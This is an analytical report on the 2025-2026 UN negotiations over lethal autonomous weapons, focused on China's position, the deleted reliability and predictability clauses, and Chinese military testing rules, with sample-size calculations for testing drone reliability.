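China has accepted more precise language on testing autonomous weapons than it has proposed itself. The expert group's chair drafted that language, and any delegation could have blocked the result. China submitted no working paper to the group in 2026. UNODA's list of that year's documents includes working papers from only two states, Egypt and Türkiye.

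### Agreements of 2019 and 2023

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. One makes risk assessments and mitigation measures part of the "design, development, testing and deployment cycle" of new technology in any weapon. The group assumed that armies already test their weapons. For the radar-hunting drone, engineers would list possible failures, such as an attack on an airport, and plan their trials around them. Another principle asks states to consider safeguards against hacking and false data, which would call for a security test.

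The group's 2019 report was more direct, since it included the wording on "rigorous testing and evaluation" that six states reused in 2022. The eleven principles do not mention training, but in its 2023 report the group asked states to give operators appropriate training and instructions "when necessary", a condition as loose as the "necessary" training in China's 2021 position paper. The group also asked states to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

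### The chair's rolling text

From 2024 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered possible points of agreement in a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so China was not yet committed to any sentence in it.

The draft describes LAWS as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can fit this description even if people can stop it, it does not kill indiscriminately and it cannot evolve. It also still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The radar-hunting drone would therefore be a LAWS despite its stored signal library, and so would the loitering munition that fell into neither of China's 2022 classes.

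In den Bosch, the chair, explained a later version of this description on 4 September 2026, in remarks that the United Nations transcribed by speech recognition. He said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An evaluator could check this in trials without proving that nobody could ever stop the weapon. He also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the attack's planners have picked out themselves. A drone sent to hunt any radar of a certain model fits the description, but the same drone sent against one air defence unit that officers have identified apparently may not, so its status could change from one mission to the next.

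China's five characteristics are much narrower, but China did not block this description. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate and title. The word stayed in the December draft but did little to narrow the description, because a weapon still counts even if it can be used on a given occasion only to injure people or destroy objects. China also did not give up its own definition for good, since the description is a working one that allows for later changes and for the exclusion of certain systems.

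#### Testing and legal review

The December draft asks states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. It gives "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" as one way to do this. This comes close to validation, but "simulations" could mean live exercises or computer models. An army could meet the request with a computer model in which every decoy behaves as the engineers expect. That would not show how the weapon handles conditions they did not expect, which is a main purpose of an operational trial.

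The draft calls for an army to understand its weapon but sets no pass mark for the weapon's performance. If an army flies its drone past 100 civilian radars in a test and the drone attacks five of them, the army now understands a serious limitation and has satisfied this clause. Whether it may use the drone depends on other clauses and on the law of war.

The same list uses "should" for legal reviews, although Article 36 already obliges China and other parties to Additional Protocol I to conduct them. The draft also calls for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots recommended deleting "significant", which it thought would permit loose interpretations. Deleting the word might force an army to send its lawyers even a trivial software patch, but keeping it lets the army decide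 for itself that the drone's new ability to recognise three more radars is not significant. Negotiators could limit that discretion by, for example, requiring a new review if a weapon treats more than one in a hundred recorded signals differently after an update.

Two further requests concern bias. The first covers unintended bias, including bias in data. If nearly all the civilian radars in the drone's training recordings come from large airports, the drone may mistake a small airfield's radar for a military one. Engineers can check for this by reporting error rates separately for each kind of radar, since a good average may hide a bad result for small airfields. The second request covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Testing the drone alone would not reveal this bias, because it is a fault in how people and machines work together.

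#### Judgment, learning and stopping

The language on human control had softened before 2026. A version from November 2024, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft no longer included this prohibition. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed" for compliance with the law, and set out several measures for states to take to ensure it.

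"Context-appropriate" is no easier to measure than "meaningful", which China had called vague in 2016. Before attacking an empty stretch of sea, a commander might exercise enough judgment by studying the area the day before, but a city would need a closer look nearer the time of the attack. The text's measures are more useful to a tester because they include limits on the types of targets, the time, the area and the number of attacks, all of which engineers can build into a drone and check on a test range.

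Another measure would prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This covers part of what China calls evolution, and would apply to every LAWS rather than only to weapons with all five characteristics. Under the draft's wording, however, the drone could keep learning to tell radars apart as long as its area, target types and other parameters stayed the same, so its error rate could still change in service.

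The draft is less strict than China about stopping a weapon. It says states should make sure that people can deactivate a LAWS in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The loitering munition without a radio receiver could meet this standard with a timer, but it would fail China's condition that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. A tester applying the draft could measure how soon the munition destroys itself after two hours in the air, while one applying China's condition would measure how often and how fast a munition stops when an officer sees a school bus and calls off the attack.

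### How reliability returned to the draft

The December draft does not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants at a meeting for observers on 28 January regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Stop Killer Robots argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless it is predictable, traceable, reliable and explainable.

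The terms overlap, but a tester would look for different things under each. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a weapon will do. A drone that destroys a radar on 99 flights out of 100 is reliable in one sense, but it is hardly predictable if nobody can tell beforehand which radar it will choose. Traceability means engineers can reconstruct how the drone reached a decision, which requires its logs. Explainability means someone can give reasons a commander would understand for the decision.

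The draft final report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 brought back predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. ICRC (2026), the Red Cross's working paper for the last session, describes paragraph 39(c) of the draft as requiring all four. The Red Cross read it together with paragraph 32, which prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

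The chair issued a revised version on the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he acknowledged some delegations' objection that certain terms in paragraph 39 were not agreed in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. He kept the terms because they mattered to many other delegations, and added wording to clarify what the concepts meant and required in this context. He did not name the terms, but they were almost certainly the four from July, since Armenia welcomed the text's "safeguards concerning reliability and bias" later that morning.

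Fifteen delegations gave first reactions before lunch. Switzerland said delegations might be able to agree on the draft, but called it the minimum basis for going further. Brazil said that wholesale deletions or further dilution would be "untenable". The Russian delegate welcomed a step towards consensus but wanted more fine-tuning. The American delegate, friendlier than later events would suggest, said the draft seemed to deal well with prohibitions and regulation and to give a robust basis for further talks. He described the remaining work on its legal wording as "really a technical exercise", and wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle.

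### The last day

By Friday, 4 September, the agreement was in doubt. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report from that day, cites two diplomatic sources who said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most governments supported. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington preferred something like guidelines to a treaty.

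The group held no formal session that Friday morning, and the public recording of the afternoon session has been cut from more than three hours to nine minutes. In it, the chair suspends the meeting, asks delegates to "stop the clock" and sends them to another room at half past seven to finish the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight and still end on its official last day. The group therefore officially adopted its report on 4 September, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), it did so in the early hours of 5 September.

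Human Rights Watch reports that the final text omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations. The text also refers only to the law of war (international humanitarian law), whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The organisation blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, because the text affirms the need for human control and judgment and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

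The table sets the December draft beside what happened to each provision by the time of adoption.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By adoption in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | No mention | Added by July, still there on 3 September, then deleted |
| Testing and evaluation | States "should" conduct them | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
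| Legal review | States "should" conduct it | "Must" on the evening of 4 September |
| Bias | States "should" prevent and mitigate it | Still there on 3 September; not among the listed deletions |
| Human judgment and control | "Needed" for compliance with the law | General requirement kept |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |

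The change on legal review is known from a statement Türkiye made about its understanding of the text before the last round of negotiations. Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those containing the word "must". Because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it accepted the word only as a reflection of duties each state already has. China is a party, so "must" would add little to its obligations. Neither the December draft nor Türkiye's statement calls for states to share their results.

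Human Rights Watch does not mention testing and evaluation. This suggests that the clause survived in some form, but it is weak evidence of the wording. If the clause did survive, the loss of "design and development" would still affect it, because engineers can cheaply replace a poor set of training recordings while they are designing the drone but can do much less if the first serious trial comes when the army is about to accept 500 of them.

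### The Washington Post's account

On 26 September the Washington Post, citing documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten much of the text on the last day, in a closed meeting without UN cameras or campaigners. They had several safeguards removed, including requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review an AI system's chosen military targets before a strike. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed the account for Xinhua, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarised it in English.

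Each country brought about ten lawyers, according to Tan's summary, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Post also noted that the Pentagon was revising its own directive on autonomous weapons, several of whose provisions resemble those the United States had removed from the Geneva text. In June, President Trump had ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, so the existing provisions remained in the directive.

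The documents support much of this account. The July draft referred to predictability and reliability, and the safeguard on reliability was still in the text around midday on 3 September. Human Rights Watch reported its absence on 7 September, nearly three weeks before the Post's article. Reuters had also named the two countries during the talks. The transcripts confirm that the final bargaining took place in another room.

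They do not show who proposed which deletion. Human Rights Watch's word "including" leaves open whether other governments wanted the same cuts. The claim about human review of targets is harder to match to a draft. The nearest passage in the December text calls for a human "assessment of legal obligations", particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. An officer could make that assessment before launch without seeing the target the drone selects. If the Post described its documents accurately, either a later draft went further or the newspaper read this passage broadly.

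### Did the deletion matter?

There is a reasonable argument for deleting the words. The law of war sets no maximum failure rate for weapons, and armies lawfully fire artillery shells even though some never explode. Requiring autonomous weapons to be reliable could present a new rule as an old one, the kind of confusion the American delegate had warned against on 3 September. Mentioning reliability also achieves little by itself, as China's papers show.

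But the group's task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and it did not have to keep to existing law. Portugal and France reminded their colleagues on 3 September that they were not negotiating a treaty. The group could have marked any new requirement as new, as the American delegate himself had suggested. The chair had also just added an explanation of what the disputed concepts required. A vague word with an agreed explanation would have been a better starting point for testers than the same word in China's papers.

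Some of the requirement probably survives indirectly. Paragraph 32 was still among the mandatory paragraphs that Türkiye listed on the evening of 4 September. To say in good faith that it can anticipate the effects of an attack, an army needs to know how its drone behaves around civilian radars, including how often it makes errors. However, this reasoning applies to a particular attack, and someone has to draw the inference. Paragraph 39(c) would have made predictability and reliability requirements in their own right, and engineers could have planned their trials around them from the start.

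### China's part in the text

The available record contains very little about what China wanted. Fifteen delegates spoke on the morning of 3 September, none of them Chinese. At least eight others were waiting to speak when the chair broke for lunch, and China may have been one of them. No Chinese delegate is heard in the last public session, on 4 September, either. The group also informally discussed the paragraphs on the role of people on the evening of 3 September, but that discussion is not in the public record.

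These two transcripts cover a small part of the group's ten days of meetings that year. This report has not established what China said about testing, reliability and human control in March or in the remaining August and September sessions, so its silence in two sessions does not show that it was silent throughout. It is also unknown whether China opposed, welcomed or ignored the American and Russian deletions in the closed meeting.

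China joined the consensus on a text that omits the word "reliable", which China uses in its own papers. This is only limited evidence of its position, because Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium also accepted the text, a day after warning against any further dilution. A delegation that objected at three in the morning would have risked losing the whole report, including its language on human control.

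Some of the other changes suited China's 2018 position, which supported a ban on use alone. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, which Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted. The references to design and development were also gone by the time the text was adopted. The adopted text is closer to China's 2018 position than to Major General Meng's statement of May 2026, which also opposed development. Russia and the United States had their own reasons to want these changes, so the match is not evidence that China asked for them.

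In Xinhua's article, Tan attributes the deletions to American and Russian diplomats, citing the Post. Tan does not mention the Chinese delegation, so the article does not show what China's diplomats did in the talks. A state news agency has an obvious interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, and Xinhua's choice to publish this one gives some idea of how Beijing wanted readers to see the talks.

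### The Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty had gained ground by the time the CCW parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the parties decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the bargaining from Geneva. Most governments initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, marking it as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate"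 and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A disputed draft sentence from Thursday would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Under such a mandate, a government could have argued that a reliability requirement was outside the group's task because the law of war contains none. Løvold describes the final mandate as having no clear content. That is a weakness for those who want a ban, but it leaves room for any government to propose rules on testing again, subject to a veto by any other.

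Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The expert group has until 2028 to finish its work. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, so the idea behind paragraph 39(c) will probably return.

Neither Løvold nor Anews describes any Chinese statement or proposal at the conference, and China's position there remains unknown. In its earlier papers, China has supported a new protocol, but in October 2025 it still wanted consensus on "working characterisations" and scope before negotiations on a binding one. The expert group has now agreed on a working characterisation. China could treat that condition as met, or argue that the description was provisional and ask the group to return to the five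 characteristics.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, so its votes can show preferences that consensus hides. On 1 December 2025 it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the draft called on the CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The totals do not show how China voted. The UN library's entry lists both China and Russia as additional sponsors, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that Russia opposed the Assembly's resolutions that autumn, so the entry is too doubtful to establish China's vote.

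The other resolution of that autumn concerned military AI in general and authorised the June 2026 meeting at which Shen Jian spoke. The Arms Control Association does not list China among the states that voted against it, so China may have voted in favour, abstained or not taken part.

In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, but did not name the states. China's vote on the resolution is also not established. A month later, the Review Conference declined to use the word "negotiate".

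## Chinese rules and technical papers on testing reliability

Chinese diplomats have asked for reliable military AI since at least 2021 but have not given a measure of reliability. The PLA needs one to decide whether a new drone is good enough to issue to the troops. The PLA has a regulation on how to make that decision, and Chinese engineers publish papers on testing equipment that acts without an operator.

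### The 2022 regulation

Xi Jinping signed the regulation, 军队装备试验鉴定规定, in February 2022 as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xinhua's English report, *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), translates the regulation's subject as "experiment and assessment". That is a poor translation, since 试验 means trying out a product and a laboratory experiment is usually 实验. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, uses "test and appraisal", which is closer. 鉴定 is a formal finding that a product meets its requirements. The "assessment" in China's diplomatic papers is probably 评估, which does not require a pass or fail result. Someone reading only the English could easily think the diplomats were referring to the army's system.

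According to Grevatt, the regulation covers status appraisal, performance testing, combat trials, and in-service and installation assessment. These make most sense as a sequence. For the radar-hunting drone, performance testing would come first. Officials would then decide in the status appraisal whether the design meets its specification. Combat trials, which the first section called operational trials, would come next. "Installation" is probably a translation of 列装, the issuing of equipment to units, so this step would be the decision on whether the drone enters service. In-service assessment continues after that, and units can supply much of the data from their normal training and exercises.

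The operational trial matters most for autonomous weapons, because it can expose a specification that was wrong from the start. *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang Zhi, 2019), an article on foreign trials of electronic warfare equipment, defines it as a trial in conditions close to combat, against opposition. It measures how effective and suitable the equipment is for its wartime missions. Wang works for PLA Unit 91776 (many PLA units use a five-digit cover number that hides what they do).

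China's military already required such trials before 2022. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment* (2020), a Chinese article on American practice, describes them as a new requirement for China's space equipment and extremely difficult to carry out. The regulation therefore reorganised a system that the PLA was still learning to use.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that the regulation stresses combat-oriented tests throughout the equipment's life, in line with the trend towards "informatisation and intelligentisation". "Intelligentisation" is the PLA's term for bringing AI into warfare, so the drafters had weapons with AI in mind. It is unclear whether they wrote separate rules for weapons that learn.

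Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military technology think tank in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the main purpose was to give the PLA, as the customer, the final decision on new weapons. It may also take part in developing them. This is sensible as far as it goes, because soldiers have to rely on a drone, while the factory selling it has little reason to look hard for faults. But a service that badly wants the drone before its rival has one may also excuse a failed trial, and Zhou did not describe any check on the PLA's judgment.

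The regulation's 56 articles, in 11 chapters, do not appear to be public. Xinhua's three-sentence English notice calls the regulation the "fundamental rule" for this work. So outsiders know the names of the stages but not the required success rates, the number of trials, or who may waive a requirement. The PLA has good reasons to hide how well a particular drone performed, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. The United States publishes its general instructions on testing while keeping many results secret, and Chinese engineers have made good use of that openness. For example, *Research on US Military Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how the Pentagon is changing its testing to cope with AI and autonomy.

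A second set of rules covers earlier stages of a weapon's life. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), the revised regulations contain 49 articles and took effect on 1 March 2025. Their subjects include quality control, acceptance procedures and cost management, and they call for high-quality, efficient and low-cost work. These aims conflict in testing, because strong evidence of reliability requires many trials.

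### How many trials reliability takes

Suppose the PLA requires its drone to complete its task 99 times in 100, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it does. By the same calculation as in the first section, it needs enough flights, *n*, that a drone at or below 99 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through all of them:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

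It therefore needs 299 flights without a failure. For a requirement of 99.9 per cent, the same formula gives 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate the army will accept gives roughly the same result, so each further nine in the requirement multiplies the number of flights by about ten. The figure of 230 flights in the first section was lower because it was based on 90 per cent confidence.

This test is hard for the manufacturer to pass. A drone with a reliability of exactly 99 per cent would fail it about 95 times in 100. To have an even chance of completing 299 flights without a failure, a drone has to be about 99.8 per cent reliable. An army that finds this too harsh can require more flights and allow some failures. It can make the same claim after 473 flights with no more than one failure, or after 628 with no more than two. But it must choose the rule before testing starts. If engineers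 see a failure on flight 250 and only then decide to continue to 473, a bad drone gets a second chance to pass, which the calculation did not allow for.

They also have to define success first. If a flight succeeds when the drone destroys a radar, destroying an airport's radar counts as a success.

#### Changed conditions

The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. A drone might succeed 99.9 per cent of the time without jamming and 70 per cent of the time under jamming. If the testers jam only 3 per cent of the flights, they will measure its reliability as 0.97 × 0.999 + 0.03 × 0.7, or 99 per cent. In a war where the enemy jams half the flights, the same drone would be 85 per cent reliable.

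The obvious remedy is to test each condition separately, but this takes many more flights. Three kinds of weather, with and without jamming, over land and over sea, make twelve combinations. Showing 99 per cent reliability in every one takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 flights. If the army can fly only 299 in total, it has about 25 for each combination, and 25 clean flights are enough to show only 88 per cent. Engineers who know the drone well can often do better, for instance by showing that rain doesn't affect its radio receiver and merging the wet and dry flights, though this is harder to show for a neural network than for a receiver.

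#### Retraining

Retraining the network after flight 299 invalidates the result, as learning in service does. The new version could be better on average and still fail on signals that the old one handled well, because the same numerical settings affect how the network treats many signals.

Some earlier test results still apply after retraining, because it doesn't affect the engine or the warhead. Engineers may therefore treat the drone as a series of separate parts and repeat only the recognition tests, perhaps by replaying thousands of recorded signals in a laboratory. But each part has to be more reliable than the drone as a whole needs to be. If the engine, the recognition software and the warhead each work 99 times in 100 and fail independently, the whole drone works only about 97 times in 100. Replayed signals also leave out much of what happens in flight, such as how the drone's own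 turn changes the next signal it receives.

### What Chinese engineers propose

Chinese technical papers propose testing methods and show which problems engineers there recognise, but they do not show what the PLA does on its ranges. Some of their authors work for the units and companies that would have to solve these problems.

The newest text is a standard issued in September 2025 by the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) sets out an overall process for the verification testing (验证测试) of unmanned systems that work together. A companion standard issued the same day covers evaluating effectiveness. The split resembles the one between verification and validation. The Chinese word for verification is ambiguous in the Tsinghua glossary, but here it clearly means testing. Both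 are group standards, which Chinese associations may issue on their own. Companies need not follow them, and they do not bind the PLA.

#### Testing a system that reacts

Engineers usually estimate a system's uncertainty before it operates by listing likely disturbances, such as wind or sensor noise, and calculating how far each could push the system off course. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *动态闭环不确定性量化理论与智能无人系统应用* that this no longer works for autonomous unmanned systems. The researchers are from Beihang University in Beijing and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state company that builds rockets and missiles.

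They object that engineers who calculate the effect of each gust in advance, with everything else held fixed, will miss the feedback from the drone's own reactions. When a gust pushes the radar-hunting drone sideways, the drone corrects its course. The correction changes the angle at which it receives the radar signal, which may change what it does next. The size of the final error therefore depends partly on these reactions.

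The authors want the system to deal with uncertainty as it operates. It would describe different disturbances, estimate each separately, compensate for those it can, absorb or suppress the rest, and adjust its decisions. Testing and further improvement complete the loop. The authors illustrate the theory with several examples of unmanned systems and expect it to increase autonomy, safety and reliability.

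The objection is sound, and it helps to explain why a success rate measured in one set of conditions is such a poor guide to performance in another. The remedy, a drone that constantly estimates its own uncertainty, could be very useful to an operator, who might call off an attack when the estimate is high. It is harder to use as evidence, because an evaluator would still have to check the estimates by flying the drone and counting its errors. If the drone reports a 1 per cent chance of error on each of 299 flights, about three flights should contain an error. Eight or nine would show that its estimates are too low.

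The paper also lists autonomous evolution of the system (系统自主进化) among its key technologies. Evolution is a design goal for these engineers, but Chinese diplomats include it in their definition of an unacceptable weapon. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because the diplomats mean only learning that exceeds human expectations, and the paper covers unmanned systems in general, many of them presumably civilian. But an engineer who wanted to stay within the diplomats' limits would need to know how much evolution they would accept.

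#### Digital trials

Computer models can avoid the cost of thousands of flights. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), all from PLA Unit 63966 in Beijing, discuss how modern war changes equipment testing and propose building the operational trial digitally. They divide the trial into subsystems and create digital models of the terrain and environment it requires. To make the models credible, they follow a cycle of modelling, testing and verification.

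The researchers designed and evaluated a digital operational trial for one unnamed type of equipment and obtained the performance indicators they needed. They concluded that digital trials are faster, cheaper and easier to run than live ones. These are real advantages for testing, but they don't show how well the equipment works. The researchers' summary of the results gives no success rates or measure of how closely the digital trial matched a live one.

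An engineer can run 2,995 simulated flights overnight, but the calculation requires independent trials, and these flights all share the model's mistakes. If the model's decoys emit a slightly weaker signal than real radars and the enemy's decoys do not, every simulated flight is wrong in the same way, and running more of them makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

Zhong and colleagues' cycle is a reasonable answer to this. An army might simulate all twelve combinations of weather, jamming and terrain, then fly sixty real sorties spread across them and compare the results. If the simulation predicts both the failures and the successes, testers can trust it more in conditions similar to those they flew. It is still least reliable in situations nobody thought to model, where a neural network is also most likely to fail.

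#### Rating autonomy

Another group of papers covers how to rate a drone's autonomy. Liu, Dou and Wang (2024) are from the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs combat aircraft. Their paper, *Overview of Development of Autonomous Evaluation Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, reviews the methods foreign researchers have used to rate drones, discusses why such ratings are difficult to draw up, and recommends that China develop its own framework for autonomous air combat. The framework would consider each stage of combat and include both the engineer's and the warfighter's points of view.

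The two points of view could easily give different answers. An engineer would call a drone that plans its own route around a storm highly autonomous. The officer who launched it may only want to know whether it chooses its target. A single score that averages the two would be little help in deciding whether a human controls the attack. It would be more informative to rate each stage separately, as the Shenyang authors' interest in stages suggests.

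*Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, treats the rating of autonomy as a new problem within the evaluation of combat effectiveness. It regards a high grade as an achievement, whereas diplomats need the same measurement to identify weapons that may be too autonomous to permit.

#### Swarms

Testing a swarm raises problems that testing a single drone does not. In *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) identify three such problems, which are unclear indicators, vague standards and backward technical methods. They sort the indicators in earlier studies into basic and composite ones, based on what the indicators mean and how evaluators calculate them, and match evaluation methods to each type. A basic indicator might be the delay on a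 radio link, and a composite one the swarm's overall ability to find targets. They also propose deriving indicators from the main technologies a swarm depends on. Much of the practice they review is American, and their table of foreign projects includes Perdix, a programme for very small cooperating drones that the United States began in 2011.

Four years earlier, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020), from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, had already written in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that swarms go far beyond what traditional testing of combat systems covers. Their reasons were that the drones coordinate by themselves, fight intelligently against an opponent, and display "emergence", meaning group behaviour that no single drone has. For example, a few drones may fly well together, while sixty may block one another's radio messages and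 circle aimlessly.

The sample-size calculation shows how much testing this takes. In the Atlas system, one operator is said to direct a swarm of 96 drones. The drones in one launch share software and messages, so a single fault can affect all of them. If the requirement is that the swarm as a whole completes its mission, each launch counts as one trial. Four successful launches then support a claim of only 47 per cent reliability, even though they include 384 drone flights. To claim 99 per cent, the army would have to launch the swarm 299 times without a failure.

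#### Records of trials

No single range is likely to fly a drone 299 times in every condition, so an army will want to pool results from several. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes how difficult this can be. Its authors belong to PLA Unit 95910 and an air force office that represents the service to manufacturers. Testers had accumulated a large amount of data from many trials of one type of equipment, but it was unclear which data they could exchange and with whom. They also classified and coded the data inconsistently and had no rules for sharing it online. Ye, Fu and colleagues wrote standards for these matters and built a platform for the exchange.

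Reliability figures depend on this work. If one test range records a missed target as a failure and another records the same event as a test aborted because of weather, the pooled result is meaningless.

Tang (2024), in *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal*, writes more bluntly that current test and appraisal work cannot meet the needs of the new system. Tang belongs to PLA Unit 32200 in Jinzhou and focuses mainly on how equipment copes with its environment. The article, published two years after the regulation, reflects one author's view. Tang advocates digital methods in it and so had a reason to stress the shortcomings of existing ones. Even so, it is unusual for a member of the PLA to describe the military's own testing as inadequate in print.

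### Doubts in the journals of 2020 to 2022

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the rest came from civilian universities or gave no affiliation. The collection stops at the end of 2022, so it shows the debate around the time the regulation appeared but not whether the regulation helped.

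The articles generally treated testing as essential to trust in intelligent weapons, and several explained why it was difficult. Some authors argued that a full evaluation is impossible because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario. Others complained that trials were expensive or might be dangerous. Testing standards were missing, and it was unclear how to measure a system's intelligence. Bresnick reports a lack of trust in systems whose intelligence was hard to verify.

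The first argument is weaker than it seems, because nobody can test an artillery shell in every scenario either. Armies rely on samples, and they understand the physics of shells well enough to know which differences between scenarios matter. Neural networks are harder to test because engineers have no comparable understanding of them, so they can't easily tell which untested scenarios resemble the tested ones.

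Authors wrote that AI still had significant limitations that made military use harder, and that autonomous weapons had reliability problems. At least one warned that unreliable AI weapons could increase the chance of war between great powers. In saying that the weapons are often unreliable, these articles go well beyond China's diplomatic papers, which treat reliability as a quality for states to maintain or improve.

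Several authors also worried about data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat. Bresnick discusses this as a problem for training AI, but it affects testing just as much. If engineers train the radar-hunting drone on recordings from exercises and then run its operational trial in another exercise, the training data and the trial will have the same unrealistic features. The drone may pass because it has learned how PLA crews behave when they play the enemy. An outside team would provide a better test if it were allowed to create situations that the drone was not trained on and its designers did not expect.

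The recommendations were often practical. They included test standards for swarms and human-machine teams, standard datasets for evaluating missiles that use AI, simulation frameworks, and dedicated facilities for unmanned equipment. Some authors argued that everyone involved, from component makers to final users, should test their own part before the parts are combined, and that the whole system then needs testing again. The 2025 standards fulfil one of these recommendations, at least on paper.

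Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence the PLA, and he notes that many would not know about its latest work and could not write about it if they did. Censorship may have removed the sharpest criticism, but his method is also biased towards finding weaknesses. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, he counted an author's recommendations as evidence of existing weaknesses. Sometimes they are, but a researcher who recommends a new test facility may simply want money to build one. The complaints about standards are more convincing, since authors at several institutions made them and the reviews of swarm testing repeat them.

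Bresnick found that many Chinese worries about trustworthy AI resemble those of American officials, though he thought the weaknesses in standards and testing might be especially relevant to the PLA.

### Which diplomatic clauses the methods could support

The PLA's regulation most closely matches the ethics paper of November 2022, in which China asked governments to evaluate AI products before use and monitor their quality afterwards. The regulation already provides for both. China's diplomats could describe these stages in Geneva without disclosing anything about a particular weapon, and other governments would at least know what kind of evidence the PLA says it collects.

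This would also strengthen the 2021 warning against premature use. Under the regulation, the PLA holds an operational trial and then formally decides whether to issue the equipment, at which point it can declare a weapon immature. The warning would be stronger if China added that no autonomous weapon should be approved for issue without a trial against an active opponent.

The calculation can be applied directly to the tiered regulation that China also proposed in 2021 and to the risk-based testing system it proposed in 2025. Officials could assign each tier a minimum reliability, which would determine the number of trials required. A tier at 90 per cent would require 29 trials without a failure, and one at 99.9 per cent would require 2,995. Governments would argue about which tier each system belongs in, but each tier would have a definite requirement.

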